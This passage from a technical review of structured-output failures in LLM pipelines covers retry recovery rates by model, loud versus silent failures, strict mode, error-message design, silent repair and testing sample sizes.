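Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts left in the context. But two other agents in the same paper started afresh each time and also solved far fewer tasks than independent attempts would have. One solved 33.2% of tasks in one attempt and 49.5% in five, but would have solved 86.7% in five if the attempts were independent. Hard tasks could therefore explain much of the gap for the first agent too.

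Yang recommends clearing the context before a retry. In Gumaan's tests, however, deleting the failed call produced the most exact repeats, because a model that always picks its most likely token repeats its output when given the same context. Clearing the context makes sense only if something else changes, such as the wording of the request or the random choice of tokens.

### Recovery rates by model

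*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) has the best measurements of recovery. Nine models answered questions in three steps, each with its own schema, which was given only in the prompt. A model could retry each step up to three times, and each retry included the validator's error message. A run with no failures takes three attempts. The fourth column shows the total number of attempts, including those in unfinished runs, divided by the number of completed runs.

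| Model | Attempts that failed | Failed first attempts later repaired | Attempts per completed run | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | 451 of 475 | 9.36 | 142 of 166 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | 59 of 59 | 3.82 | 82 of 82 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 40 of 40 | 3.57 | 70 of 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | 26 of 26 | 3.56 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | 24 of 25 | 3.51 | 69 of 70 |
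| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | 14 of 14 | 3.17 | 84 of 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 12 of 12 | 3.15 | 84 of 84 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | 11 of 11 | 3.13 | 85 of 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | 9 of 9 | 3.11 | 82 of 82 |

Retries can also succeed more often than they would if attempts were independent. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed every first attempt because it wrapped its JSON in a code fence (rows of backticks), which the prompt forbade. Independent retries would have failed every time too, but the model fixed 95% of these failures once it received the error message. It still needed three times as many attempts per completed run as the best models.

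In all 24 failures it never repaired, the same field was too long on every attempt. In 23 of them, the first two attempts also had a code fence, so the parser reported the fence and did not check the length. The first error message about the length came just before the last attempt. Verma suggests removing the fence before composing the message, but did not test this.

The perfect recovery rates for the best models are based on very few failures. A model that repaired nine of nine failures could still have a true recovery rate as low as about 72%. Recovery may also vary within a task. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tools, the chance that Claude Sonnet 4 followed a mistake with a correct action ranged from 9% to 63%, depending on the step.

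### Loud and silent failures

A validator caught all of these failures, and they wasted only time and tokens. A malformed call is usually safe to repeat because nothing has run yet. A call that fails while running is more dangerous because, for example, a payment may have gone through before the connection timed out. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that blind retries often repeated actions that had already succeeded, and that checking the outside system's state before retrying greatly reduced this.

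Silent failures cause damage in later steps. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a database query that runs without errors but groups the data by the wrong key.

Badly designed software can hide a failure that would otherwise be obvious. In the medical pipeline described in *MDIA* (2026), the parser rejected decisions that arrived in a code fence, and the engine then sent the case down a default route without reporting the failure. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) describes a coding pipeline whose small model wrote malformed JSON 30% to 40% of the time. The engine passed the broken text to the next step, which had to work from fragments without the original question.

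*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports a similar fault in a personal assistant. A parser expected three lines per item, so when the model left out a line, every later field shifted by one place. Users received messages with a separator where the title should have been.

Wu studied 22 silent incidents in this system over eight weeks. People reading the output discovered about 70% of them, after 13 hours to 60 days, while more than 4,000 automated tests mostly kept passing. The study left out anything the tests caught, so it doesn't measure how well the tests worked. Most of the incidents also had causes other than malformed output. But the delays show that a silent failure can leave a pipeline acting on bad data for weeks.

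Later steps in a pipeline don't reliably catch bad data. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tool results of six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The models reported a problem in 91.3% of cases with an explicit error and 58.8% of cases with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases with no planted fault, so some of the 58.8% is probably luck. Telling the models to check each result made no difference.

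### When the model with more rejections is better

Silent failures can reverse a choice between two models. Take a ten-step pipeline in which one wrong value spoils the result. Model A's output is malformed 1% of the time, and 5% of its valid outputs contain a wrong value. Model B's output is malformed 10% of the time, but only 2% of its valid outputs are wrong. If *s* is the share of valid outputs that are wrong, the chance that a run finishes with the right result is

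[(1 − *p*^(*r* + 1)) × (1 − *s*)]^*n*

| Outcome of a run | A, no retries | B, no retries | A, three retries | B, three retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops with an error | 9.6% | 65.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Finishes with the right result | 54.1% | 28.5% | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| Finishes with a wrong result | 36.3% | 6.4% | 40.1% | 18.3% |

Without retries, Model A produces more correct results than Model B, but also nearly six times as many wrong ones. With retries, Model B produces more correct results and fewer wrong ones, although the validator rejects ten times as many of its outputs. Model B needs about 11% more attempts per step than a model that never fails validation, which is worthwhile if a wrong result means paying the wrong invoice.

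Retries also raise the share of wrong results, from 6.4% to 18.3% for B, because runs that would have stopped now continue and can go wrong later. A developer who counts only finished runs would see a large improvement and miss the increase in wrong results. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 may show a similar trade-off in data extraction.

### What failures cost in practice

Few companies publish failure rates from working products, but Sweep, which makes a coding agent for JetBrains editors, did so in *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization*. The agent's search-and-replace edits failed about 13% of the time, while its file reads and searches failed less than 1% of the time. In 77% of the failed edits, the text to be replaced wasn't in the file.

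Many of these failures happened because Claude tends to put spaces on blank lines, which JetBrains editors delete when they save a file. The next time Claude tried to edit that code, it quoted the version with the spaces, which no longer existed, so it had to read the file again and retry. The user paid for the extra tokens and waited longer, though neither the model nor the editor was really at fault.

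Malformed output can be expensive. Grok 4 Fast's 61% saving in Bölük's benchmark means it had been writing about 2.6 times as many output tokens as it needed. Bölük also reports a saving of about 20% for Gemini, whose edits failed less often. Failed attempts add input tokens too, because the harness resends the whole conversation with every call. A failed edit of 500 tokens at the start of a 100-call session adds about 50,000 input tokens, although developers often charge less for text their servers have already processed.

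When an agent has a fixed number of steps, malformed output also uses up steps. In *Stargazer* (2026), a benchmark in which agents fit models to astronomical data, Qwen-3.5-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 often submitted malformed JSON. The harness repaired some of it, but the rest consumed steps without advancing the analysis.

*Thinking in Graphs with CoMAP* (2026) reports error rates for a system that helps teachers plan projects and retries invalid JSON. Invalid JSON occurred in 0.49% of calls, violations of the system's own structural rules in 1.53%, and irrelevant or invented content in 0.99%. Once retries have dealt with most parsing errors, violations of rules that a general JSON parser doesn't check can matter more.

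### Strict mode

Strict mode is the most direct remedy for loud failures, but many existing schemas don't meet its requirements. In *Benchmarking LLM Structured Outputs*, Moores compared eight test schemas with OpenAI's documented rules and found that six broke them. He used a local program instead of sending the schemas to OpenAI, and the program rejects a type that can be either a string or null, which OpenAI now allows. Many of the violations were missing declarations that a script could add.

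Moores's results for Claude show the risk of leaving schema enforcement off. Given a schema with seven levels of nesting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned the nested object as one long string in all 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 7 of 20. The server reported success each time. Anthropic's strict mode, which Moores doesn't mention, should prevent this error, and a validator in the developer's own code would catch it with or without strict mode.

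In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) sent ten models prompts designed to provoke bad tool calls. The models invented 34 tools when the prompt described the available ones, and 3 when they used Amazon's tool-calling interface. Llama 3.1 8B still made faulty calls through this interface in 62% of cases, so the interface can't have fully enforced the schemas, though Iyer treats it as doing so. A mode that strictly enforced them would probably do better.

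No schema check can catch a valid call to the wrong tool. In a separate test with scripted calls, Iyer gave tools the arguments meant for other tools, and 15% of these calls passed. For example, a call to `delete_file` with the path meant for `read_file` is valid.

### Better error messages

Retries can succeed much more often when the error message lists the permitted alternatives. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small models play text games with a limit of four calls. Messages that gave the location of the error, the value found and the permitted alternatives raised success by 44 and 42 percentage points over the raw error text. Most of the gain came from the alternatives, and JSON and prose messages worked almost equally well. If a model sends "celsius" to the weather tool, the validator should therefore list "C" and "F" instead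 of just rejecting the value.

The position of the message matters too. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) repeated the error in a new user message, with an instruction to retry, correct the call or stop. At 30 points in real coding sessions, this raised the share of correct next actions from 21% to 56% for one Qwen model and from 23% to 58% for another.

But the best position for the note depends on the model. When the note replaced the failed call instead of following it, Llama 3.3 70B stopped after 2% of the errors it couldn't fix, down from 95% with no note. A wrong diagnosis can also make a model retry uselessly. None of this helps with wrong values, because those failures are silent and produce no message.

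### For and against silent repair

Silent repair means the harness corrects an output and carries on without telling the model. It uses no extra tokens and can work very well. Sweep began deleting the spaces on blank lines before it saved Claude's edits, and updated the conversation to match, so Claude later saw the file's actual contents. Edit failures fell from 13% to 8%. The figures compare periods before and after the change, so something else may have contributed to the drop, but the mechanism is convincing.

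Removing a code fence is similarly harmless, though it often isn't enough. In Verma's data, it would have made 37 of Claude Sonnet 5's 41 fenced outputs valid, but only 290 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 640. Most of the rest exceeded a length limit, so the harness has to validate the output again after removing the fence.

Repair becomes dangerous when the harness has to guess. Iyer tested a program that accepts any tool name within one letter of a real one. It accepted about a third of the invented names, turning harmless errors into real, possibly unintended actions. Deleting a key like `forceMatchCount` in Pi carries a similar risk.

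Even cautious repair can hide lost data, because the repaired document can look complete when the model never finished it. *templar* (2026), a system that builds templates for radiology reports, keeps only the complete parts of a broken JSON document. This prevented 12 failures, all with models running locally. But some of the models had been repeating themselves until they hit the output limit, in one case writing the same value 1,714 times.

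Silent repair also hides changes in the model's behaviour from the developer, and if Ronacher is right about Claude Code, silent repair during training can teach a model bad habits. A pipeline should repair only errors with one possible reading, such as a code fence, and log every repair. It should return anything else to the model with a clear message.

### Choosing formats and testing again

A developer can also give each model the format it handles best. Sweep reports that GPT-5 works best with OpenAI's patch format and Claude with search-and-replace. Supporting both means maintaining and testing two tools. Bölük argues that model developers won't do this work for their competitors, so the maintainers of open-source harnesses will have to.

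Dropping a strict format altogether is riskier. The pipeline in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* stopped failing on malformed JSON when its developers let the small model write numbered steps in plain language. But almost any text passes as plain language, so the pipeline lost a check that could catch a bad answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used a code fence in Verma's 502 attempts, but Claude Sonnet 5 used one in 35 of 199 attempts on the same set of questions. A pipeline without fence removal would have started failing after a seemingly routine upgrade. The two models ran with different sampling settings, but developers may well change those when they upgrade. A new harness or host can cause similar problems, so developers should rerun an acceptance test after any of these changes.

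Longer pipelines need larger tests. If a model makes no errors in *N* independent calls, its true error rate is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence. If a pipeline makes 100 calls per run without retries, the error rate must be below about 0.1% for 90% of runs to finish, and showing that takes about 3,000 calls with no errors. Recorded sessions make better test cases than fresh requests, as the bug in Pi showed. Some cases also need known correct answers, so that the test checks values as well as form.
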